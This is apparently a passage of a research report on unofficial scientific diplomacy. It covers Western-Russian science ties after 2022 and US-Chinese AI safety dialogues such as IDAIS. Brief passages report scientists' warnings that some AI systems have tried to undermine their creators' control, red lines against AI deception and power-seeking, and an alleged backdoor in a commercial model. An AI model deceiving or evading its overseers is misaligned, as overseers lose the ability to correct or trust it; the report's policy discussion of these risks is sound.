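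The United States moved more slowly. In June 2022 the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with institutions affiliated with the Russian government. Scientists could finish existing projects but not begin new ones. Arctic research was among the fields that suffered, according to Russia Matters' *Arctic Experts Highlight Importance of Track 2 Cooperation Between US and Russia* (2025). In the early 1980s, by contrast, an environmental agreement kept some American and Soviet earth scientists working together.

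Conferences also shut Russians out. Two days after the invasion, the International Mathematical Union moved its 2022 congress from St Petersburg to an online format. Doel writes that international forums have since excluded Russian scientists, and that some joint papers have appeared without their names. Journals were more open, and publishers told Physics Today that they had no plans to refuse Russian authors (*Ukraine invasion triggers push to cut science ties with Russia*).

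Alexander Sergeev, then president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told the state news agency TASS that the heads of foreign academies were refusing contact. He named the American NAS among the partners with which relations were frozen. Chen reports in *Leading Russian scientist says Chinese have stopped cooperating after Ukraine invasion* that Sergeev also said Chinese researchers had "pressed pause" without explanation. Some Chinese scientists, however, said they had received no instructions to stop.

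### How CERN ended its cooperation

CERN took almost three years to end its cooperation with Russia. On 8 March 2022 its Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, but left the 2019 cooperation agreement in force. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one party gives six months' written notice, as CERN explained when the Council decided in December 2023 to let those with Russia and Belarus lapse. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and cooperation with Russia on 30 November. People from Russian institutes who already held CERN passes in mid-2022 could keep working until then, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), but CERN issued no new passes.

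By the last week of CERN's cooperation with Russian institutes, fewer than 350 of its scientists still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them did not live in Geneva, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). Another 90 or so had found positions at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN's research community numbers about 17,000. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that some of the Russians at CERN had signed statements against their government, which made it dangerous for them to go home.

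The Council made two exceptions. Russian citizens employed by institutes in other countries can continue at CERN, and so can staff of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Council kept its agreement with JINR but also the restrictions of March 2022, as CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms. Under these restrictions, neither laboratory's scientists sit on the other's councils and committees, and the two hold no joint conferences.

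Because the cooperation agreement had a fixed term, CERN could leave without breaking its commitments, and the scientists had time to find other jobs. But the member governments had to decide in late 2023 whether to renew it and could not wait for the war to end.

### The argument over scientific sanctions

Ukraine's academy went further than most others by ending cooperation with individual Russian scientists as well as institutions. The National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine (2022) also left an international association of academies that had neither condemned the invasion nor called for an end to it. By then the fighting had badly damaged the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, which housed a new neutron source.

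Supporters of cutting ties point out that Russian institutions had taken sides. Plastun, a Ukrainian scholar, cites a letter in which university rectors called on Russians to support the army and the president, and another in which 276 employees of the Lebedev Physical Institute backed the war. The letters are good evidence against the claim that Russian science is apolitical, but weaker evidence of what the signatories believed, since the government had just made it a crime to call the war an invasion. Some supporters also hoped that isolation would lead Russians to demand political change, but there is little sign that it has.

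John Holdren, the former CISAC chairman, and several colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 against abandoning Russian scientists. The historian Maria Rentetzi argued that scientific sanctions do not work. A global academy of young researchers asked institutions to maintain their collaborations, according to Research Professional News' *Plea comes as national academies in Russia and Belarus are suspended*. Members of the Russian academy's presidium also appealed for scientific ties to continue, in a statement republished by the Russian Pugwash Committee (2022). The presidium members had an obvious interest in keeping their access to foreign laboratories and journals.

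Much of the dispute is about whether it is possible to cut off a state's institutions without punishing the people who work in them. CERN and the publishers tried to do this, either by judging scientists only on their employer or by not judging them at all. But the state owns most research institutes in Russia, so a physicist who stays there can seldom choose an acceptable employer, and the policy works best for scientists who can emigrate.

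Doel concludes that advocates of cutting ties have prevailed this time, unlike in the 1970s and 1980s. American scientists working with Russians, or willing to start, have become hard to find. She tentatively suggests two reasons. Cold War exchanges gave researchers data they could not get elsewhere, whereas global networks now supply much of what they need. Scientists on both sides also used to see the Cold War as a common enemy that threatened academic freedom, and that feeling has faded.

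The argument about data fits some fields better than others. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, and measurements from Canada can't replace those taken there, yet that work stopped too. Governments' decisions probably mattered more. In 1980 the NAS let American scientists decide individually whether to visit the Soviet Union, whereas in 2022 the German research ministry ordered a suspension within 48 hours of the invasion, before scientists could debate it.

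### Pressure inside Russia

Treason cases have made foreign contact dangerous even for Russian scientists whose employers approved it. Since 2022 the security service has arrested three specialists in high-speed aerodynamics from one institute in Novosibirsk. Courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in prison in May 2024 and Alexander Shiplyuk to 15 that September. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and conference talks and found no secrets in them. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence.

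The Russian government has also banned many of the Western organisations that would normally host security talks. Under a 2015 law it can declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", and Russians who collaborate with one risk fines or prison. It declared the British think tank Chatham House undesirable in April 2022 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Blacklists UK Think Tank Chatham House as 'Undesirable'*, 2022). It did the same to RAND in December 2023 and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2024. By March 2025, when Russia banned the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), the list included 207 organisations, 27 of them German (DGAP, 2025).

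Russia banned the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that September. Its director-general said in a statement that "even the Soviet Union was committed to this dialogue" (RUSI, 2025). The comparison is fair, because the Soviet Communist Party's leaders approved the CISAC talks in 1980, a year after the invasion of Afghanistan.

### Istanbul, Belgrade and the internet

Despite the war, Pugwash brought together security experts and former officials from the United States, Russia and Europe for two small online roundtables in May and June 2023. At the second, participants wanted the American and Russian governments to protect arms control from the effects of the war (Pugwash, 2023). One proposal was to invoke the "urgent consultations" clause of the two countries' 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war.

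In April 2024, seventeen experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe met in person in Istanbul. Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on Strategic Arms Control* (2024) is more pessimistic than the record of the online meetings. The participants thought that how the war ended would largely decide whether the two governments negotiated at all, and they saw no powerful group in Moscow, Beijing or Washington pressing for an agreement. Pugwash held further workshops in Istanbul that May, Belgrade in October and Istanbul in January 2025. The Belgrade and January meetings had 20 participants each. Pugwash has not published their nationalities, so Russian attendance is likely but unconfirmed.

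The cities were practical choices because Turkey and Serbia have not joined the Western sanctions and Russians can fly there directly. Pugwash had similarly learned in the 1960s to choose places that East Germans could reach. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the banned Carnegie Endowment, paid for the January meeting, according to Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on Nuclear Risk Reduction Dialogue* (2025).

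RAND ran a dialogue between American and Russian arms control specialists. They agreed that a slow decline in relations was the most likely future, and drew up measures to reduce the danger even if relations became much worse. They chose to discuss scenarios because they could not have agreed on how to settle the present disputes. Even if they had reached an agreement, there was "no appetite in the capitals" to hear it, according to Russia Matters' *Scenarios for the Future of US-Russia Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (2025).

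Experts from Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council met in Geneva in December 2023. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises their follow-up online session in June 2024 on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems.

Other efforts did not last. Stepanova's report on the retired officers' discussions, in *U.S.-Russia Military to Military Dialogue*, came out after the invasion and notes that most of the activities it had cited as ways to reduce tension had been suspended.

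Whether the American and Russian academies still talk is harder to establish. Sergeev described their relations as frozen in 2022, but the National Academies' undated web page *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the Russian dialogue as in progress. Rita Guenther, who has led such meetings for the National Academies for years, joined three Russians on 3 February 2026 in *Trialogue Live*, an online discussion run by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. She spoke of the academy's unofficial talks with Russians as something to continue, but neither she nor the web page dates a meeting since the invasion. The arms control talks may have gone on while the academies' general relationship stopped, as in 1980, but this is a guess.

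### Who was listening

The Russians who still take part are close to their government, and some say so openly. PIR Center's *Rebuilding the Russian-American Dialogue on Global Security* states that the center's unofficial diplomacy follows the position and priorities of the Russian Foreign Ministry. Visitors to Moscow can also meet senior officials. In October 2025, a month after the ban on the Royal United Services Institute, the Russian academy and the Russian Pugwash Committee invited Pugwash's secretary general, the physicist Karen Hallberg, and its president, Hussain Al-Shahristani. The two met Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister who deals with arms control, according to Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025). The Russian government evidently still wanted contact, as long as it could choose whom to invite.

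Former American officials who are not scientists have met even more senior Russians. In April 2023 Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and two other foreign policy experts spent several hours with the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York. They later briefed the White House, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Former US officials held secret negotiations concerning Ukraine with Russians* (2023). Bloomberg's *Former Council on Foreign Relations Chief Defends Russia Meetings* (2023) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry called the meeting an ordinary discussion and denied that anyone had talked about a peace plan.

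Access can also be used to deceive. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russian think tanks promote Kremlin interests in the West* claims that the Kremlin uses selected experts to pass false signals to Western diplomats and think tanks, including suggestions that Putin may make concessions over Ukraine and hints of nuclear escalation. The experts then report what they hear to the Presidential Administration and the intelligence services. The Estonian service gives no individual cases and wants Western governments to restrict these institutes, so its account needs some caution. But if it is right, the Russian side of the channel passes the tests of access and use, and Western participants may be worse off for taking part.

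Even experts loyal to their government can be informative. At the February 2026 discussion, Feodor Voitolovsky, who directs an institute of the Russian academy, said that Moscow had been unwilling to discuss nuclear weapons in 2022 and 2023, when the Biden administration offered talks, but was now ready to do so before the war ended. Another Russian, Anton Khlopkov, described a problem of access in Washington when he asked the Americans to name people in the Trump administration who knew the subject, because he could not think of many.

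The discussion took place two days before the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The previous September Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Trump had reacted favourably in public, but his government had not formally replied.

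Matthew Bunn of Harvard favoured accepting. He also said that he and other Americans had agreed with Russians on a narrower point in their talks. New START was the last treaty to ban interference with the satellites and other sensors each country uses to count the other's missiles, and both groups thought the ban should outlive the treaty. Unofficial talks can produce specific technical understandings like this one, but neither government is known to have adopted it. The treaty lapsed on 5 February. In Pugwash's address to a conference in Moscow five weeks later, Hallberg was still urging both governments to observe its limits for a year (Pugwash, 2026).

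### Were security talks spared again?

Security talks survived better than ordinary scientific cooperation, though less securely than in the 1980s. After 2022 no Western academy is known to have announced an exception like the one the NAS made for CISAC. The meetings that continued, with perhaps 20 people at each, did so mostly because private groups could raise money from foundations and find a city that would admit everyone.

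Western governments and academies cut off most ordinary scientific cooperation, but the threat to security talks came from the Russian government, which banned the think tanks and made Russians liable to prosecution for working with them. A Western academy could exempt security talks from its own boycott, but it could not protect Russian participants from prosecution at home.

Contacts between Russian and Western scientists have so far had no recorded effect on policy. Moscow refused official arms control talks throughout 2024, apparently to put pressure on American policy towards Ukraine, according to British Pugwash's *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2024* (2025). Moscow later softened its position, but Putin made his New START offer publicly, and no one has traced it to an unofficial meeting.

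## AI safety dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, 2019–2026

Western and Chinese experts have discussed AI in organised, unofficial talks since about 2019. These talks have continued through trade disputes and restrictions on computer chips, but most are too new to have gone through a crisis like those over Berlin, Cuba or Ukraine. The best documented are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), because the participants publish what they agree on.

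### How IDAIS works

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. The group met from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists 19 signatories of their statement, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions. At the second dialogue, in Beijing, 13 of the 25 listed signatories worked at Chinese institutions.

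The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, organises the series. According to the International Dialogues on AI Safety website, which does not name the forum's donors, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Local partners that have helped to host the meetings include the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (where Yao is dean) and an AI governance group at the University of Oxford.

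Each dialogue lasts two to four days. The participants compare research, discuss policy and draft a consensus statement, which they publish in English and Chinese. They have usually presented it to people in power afterwards. In Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, they met a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

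The dialogues' access to the Chinese government is easier to document than their access to the American one. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and attended the Shanghai dialogue. The organisers report that Chinese officials at a meeting in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the scientists' proposals, but they name none of these officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the government to act. The organisers describe no similar meeting with serving American officials, though some American participants had worked in government. Edward Felten, who signed the first statement, was a technology adviser in Barack Obama's White House.

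### From red lines to cyberattacks

At Ditchley Park, the scientists called for coordinated research and regulation to prevent "unacceptable risks". In Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, they were more specific and proposed red lines for AI development. They said nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They also said that coordination between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, though most of the evidence about Pugwash supports a more modest claim about the scientists' role.

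In Venice that September, they worked out how governments might enforce the red lines. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A developer would first test a new model against early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest the model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the model is very unlikely to cause harm. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

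The scientists also wanted an international body of national safety authorities. It would get states to adopt a minimum set of precautions, such as registering models, and could later set standards for checking compliance. Countries might make access to their markets conditional on meeting these standards. Special funds would pay for research on safety and verification and would eventually grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development.

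The group that issued the Venice statement had agreed on the red lines six months earlier, although Gardels calls the statement the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI. Gardels edits *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The signatories included Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Sam Bowman, who worked at the American company Anthropic, though Gardels describes the participants as "disinterested scientists".

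The Shanghai dialogue of 22 to 25 July 2025 was about deception. The scientists wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to make developers test and monitor advanced models, and researchers to find ways to make systems safe from the start instead of correcting them later. They also returned to the red lines, this time insisting that other countries be able to verify that developers respected them.

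At the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the scientists concentrated on how people might misuse AI. Their bilingual statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly. They mentioned the loss of control over AI systems, a central subject of the earlier dialogues, mainly as a future danger.

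The London recommendations on cyberattacks included:

- Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A legal agreement would set these levels, because voluntary promises were not enough.
- Developers would give trusted defenders early access to a powerful model, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.
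- The leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, would share warning signs of attacks.

On biology, the signatories wanted governments to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their orders. They also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data for models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall these models after release.

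Technology partly explains the change of subject. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released that April, had shown unprecedented skill at cyberattacks and alarmed both governments. The new subject was also politically easier, because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries and neither government has to admit that its own laboratories are the problem. The scientists also asked for less intrusive oversight. In Venice they had proposed an international body that might one day audit safety rules across countries, while in London they recommended that each leading country learn to evaluate advanced models for itself.

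The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. In English, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, but the official Chinese translation defines them as people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The stakes given in the last paragraphs are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Such differences do little harm in an appeal to governments, but in an agreement on cyberattacks the two definitions could cause a serious dispute. CISAC and its Chinese counterpart compiled their nuclear glossary to avoid problems of this kind.

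### Talks behind closed doors

Other dialogues publish much less. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, according to *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from mid-2026. The episode's description does not name the dialogue. Its dates and subject match those of the dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held since 2019, so it is probably the same one.

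Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has taken part in talks on military AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS that she joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She said people spoke more openly there because they did not have to produce a public consensus. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations planned an AI meeting for late 2026.

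These meetings are mostly for policy experts and former officials, while IDAIS relies on senior computer scientists. According to KPBS, American participants tend to raise cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while the Chinese government thinks more about the stability of its rule and making its own hardware. Shanahan says his Chinese counterparts now acknowledge that China is behind in some areas but consider AI too important not to discuss.

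The weak point of these dialogues may be the US government's lack of interest. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration paid less attention to them than earlier administrations had. An American expert can have an excellent conversation in Shanghai and find nobody at home who wants to hear about it. The Americans in RAND's talks with Russian specialists had the same problem.

### Reports that scientists write together

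Scientists from rival countries can also work on the same document without holding a dialogue. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence about the risks of advanced AI. A British government department provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and its outside reviewers came from organisations such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Carnegie Endowment.

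The report has had some influence on Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that probably co-hosts Edelman's dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) recommends organising the official talks around the report's three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, failures of AI systems, and wider effects on society. The two governments could then at least sort their disagreements under the same headings, though there is no sign yet that they have adopted her suggestion.

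Singapore hosts a similar effort. Scientists met there in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the results of the second meeting. The United Nations also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its leaders declined to recommend policies in their first report because they feared this would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

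Joint writing requires fewer visas than a conference and gives scientists a reason to correspond between meetings, but it is a poor way to send a government an urgent message. It also depends heavily on a few people. Bengio helped to found IDAIS, chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so these efforts seem to rely on fewer people than their number suggests.

### The missing evidence from August 2022

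The only Taiwan crisis since these dialogues began followed Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, before IDAIS existed. Edelman's dialogue was already under way, if his figure of seven years is correct, and it survived the crisis in the sense that people were still taking part several years later. This does not show whether they met in the weeks after the visit or waited until tensions had eased.

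No public account dates a meeting of any AI dialogue to August 2022 or the months just after it. Sarah Beran's account of Track II during the rupture concerned military contacts, not AI. The gap is harder to interpret because China still had strict pandemic border controls. Quarantine rules, rather than Taiwan, may have stopped in-person meetings, and dialogues held by video could have continued without outsiders noticing. The organisers could settle the question by publishing their meeting dates.

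### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told KPBS that the agreement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level", meaning unofficial talks.

Part of his account is plausible. The subject was narrow and technical enough for experts to work through. Chinese officials would have wanted to know what "human control" covered before their president accepted the phrase, since a computer that detects incoming missiles can shape a leader's decision without making it. Private experts could discuss such cases without committing their governments. Shanahan took part in talks on military AI and could have heard the idea develop.

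The word "only" is harder to justify. The United States, Britain and France had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official openly urged China and Russia to do the same, so China could have learned the American position from public statements. The two leaders' promise also required very little of them, because neither government was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

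Shanahan had also taken part in the talks he was judging, as Robert McNamara had when he credited the Pugwash channel to Hanoi with preparing the Paris talks. No Chinese participant or government document is known to support Shanahan's claim. The talks may well have helped officials choose their words, but there is not enough evidence that the two presidents would have failed to agree without the talks.

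The wording became an issue again two years later, after Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch any major military operation without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons.

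The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a milder version, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention military operations in that passage. Both accounts may be accurate, but they describe different promises. Experts from the two sides could usefully work out what counts as a "major" operation and how much a human must do to be "involved".

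### Governments return to the subject

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They then held none for more than two years, while scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met three more times. This is a clear case of scientists staying in contact without official talks, but the talks had lapsed because officials did not arrange another round, not because of a crisis.

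Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart their governments' talks on AI. Two months later, Chow reported that the governments had announced few details. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat and one of Chow's sources, supported the talks because they would show Americans where China was going with AI and help them understand its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, a rationale that might not reassure Chinese officials.

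At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

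On 10 November Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. After returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

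In April the scientists had asked the United States and China to share warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and by September the two presidents had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The scientists may have influenced the agreement, since the ideas are similar and IDAIS had earlier presented its views to Chinese officials. But Mythos had frightened both governments directly, and a hotline is an obvious proposal for rivals to make. None of the officials involved has publicly traced the channel to IDAIS.

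The new official talks could still make scientists more useful. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups know most about advanced AI, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. She suggests that each country start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. An official who received a warning that a model had behaved dangerously would need someone to explain what it meant.

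The official channel also depends on Trump and Xi, who agreed to it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Travel, chips and copied models

Contact between researchers was already becoming harder while the presidents were on good terms. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to interact directly. She wants them to be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder or hurt their employers. The pressure comes from both governments. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States,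 where IDAIS has never met.

American export rules limit what participants can share. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its export blacklist, four months after Tang Jie signed the Venice statement. Anyone can still discuss published research, but passing unpublished technical information to a blacklisted company can require a licence. A cautious lawyer at an American laboratory might prefer that its staff avoid such discussions.

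Another dispute is about copying models through "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, Americans argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards. American models have also come under suspicion in China, where a government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and the company Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model.

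In September Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI. The official talks can evidently survive a serious economic dispute when both leaders want them.

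The two governments are also building separate groups of partner countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. By then, the United States had 24 signatories for Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Both efforts give officials other forums to attend, though neither prevents scientists from meeting.

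### IDAIS beside Pugwash

IDAIS has developed about as quickly as early Pugwash, which also held five meetings in its first three years. The two differ more in how they work than in their pace.

| | Pugwash, 1957–62 | IDAIS, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A committee of American, Soviet and British scientists | Safe AI Forum staff, with four founding scientists |
| Who paid | Cyrus Eaton at first, later several donors | Donors the organisers do not name, but no corporate AI laboratories |
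| What came out | Private proceedings available to heads of state, with some public statements | Public statements in two languages, usually followed by private briefings |
| Who held the secrets | Governments | Mainly companies |

IDAIS has better staff support than Pugwash had when it borrowed Eaton's assistant. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But the Safe AI Forum's founders are on one side of the relationship. Pugwash had Soviet committee members, and CISAC eventually had a permanent Chinese counterpart. IDAIS has Chinese founders and hosts, but its website lists no standing Chinese committee that could keep the dialogue going on its own.

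Personal ties are strong for such a new group. Eleven people, including Heide and McGurk, signed all of the first three statements, and all four founders were in London for the fifth dialogue. Some ties are much older than IDAIS. Yao taught at American universities for nearly thirty years before he moved to Tsinghua, and Zhang worked for Microsoft. Their years in the West make conversation easier, as was the case with the Caltech-trained physicist Zhou Peiyuan. Yao and Zhang may be hard to replace, and Yao turns 80 in December 2026.

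It is unclear how freely the Chinese participants speak. Historians learned only decades later, from archives, how closely officials had controlled China's early Pugwash participants. No comparable records on IDAIS are public. The organisers describe meetings with Chinese officials held after the participants had finished their statements, but this does not show whether anyone in Beijing had seen the proposals beforehand.

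Public statements also strain IDAIS. At Stowe in 1961, the Pugwash scientists could disagree about Soviet nuclear tests and still have useful private discussions, whereas IDAIS participants sign a common text that both governments can read. A Chinese professor might be willing to hear an American criticise China's AI policy in a closed room but unable to sign anything that implied the same criticism. Statements limited to dangers from terrorists and criminals avoid this problem but leave out what the two governments might do to each other.

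Company secrets are the largest difference from the nuclear dialogues. Nuclear scientists' secrets belonged to their governments, so the Central Military Commission could give Zhu permission to discuss nuclear arms with Americans. An AI researcher may also need permission from an employer, which may regard the foreign participants as competitors. Executives or researchers from Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI and Anthropic have signed IDAIS statements, but signing a list of red lines reveals nothing about a company's models. Explaining in detail how a safeguard works could help someone bypass it.

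The Venice participants wanted to develop ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI systems without learning protected information. They suggested independent audits, records kept by software and devices built into AI chips. Scientists tackled a similar problem in 1962 with sealed seismic stations, but they knew which signal they were looking for. AI researchers do not yet agree on which measurements would show that a model is safe.

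## How the AI dialogues would fare in a Taiwan crisis

The Chinese government claims Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people with its own elected leaders, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including those AI companies use to train their best models.

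Relations between the United States and China were calm in November 2026. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and Trump replied that it did not support Taiwanese independence. Nine days later the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of Taiwan's 22 top local posts, twice as many as in 2022. Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that the result makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections.

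Any crisis would probably be limited. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists the main confrontations between the United States and China since 1995 and finds that both governments tried to calm most of the recent ones. The dialogues would face different threats during military exercises after a political visit, a blockade lasting months, and a war between American and Chinese forces.

### Exercises after a political visit

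Military exercises alone have not stopped the dialogues. Since IDAIS first met in October 2023, China has announced large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, April 2025 and December 2025, and the scientists have continued to meet in Venice, Shanghai and London. But none of those meetings fell in the same week as an exercise, so nobody had to decide whether to travel during one.

Official talks had a closer test in early November 2026. China held an unannounced exercise that officials in Taipei called "silent intimidation", according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). Dir.bg's *Китай проведе мащабно военно учение с над 100 кораба край Тайван* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, says the exercise involved more than 100 naval and coast guard ships, a larger deployment than in December 2025. American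 and Chinese officers still discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) reports that American political and business figures met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing on 12 November.

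This was an easy test because China was not punishing the United States for anything. A foreign intelligence official told Reuters that Beijing seemed to have designed the exercise to apply pressure without provoking a diplomatic reaction. After a political visit, Beijing wants to show its displeasure, as it did in 2022 by halting eight official channels.

For private organisations, April 2023 is a better guide. Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, had accepted an award from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, in New York and met the speaker of the House at the Reagan Library in California. China responded with three days of military exercises. It also sanctioned the institute and the library, and forbade Chinese universities, organisations and individuals to cooperate with either. Other American think tanks could continue working with Chinese partners. An AI dialogue would therefore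 be in most danger if its host or donor had also welcomed a Taiwanese leader.

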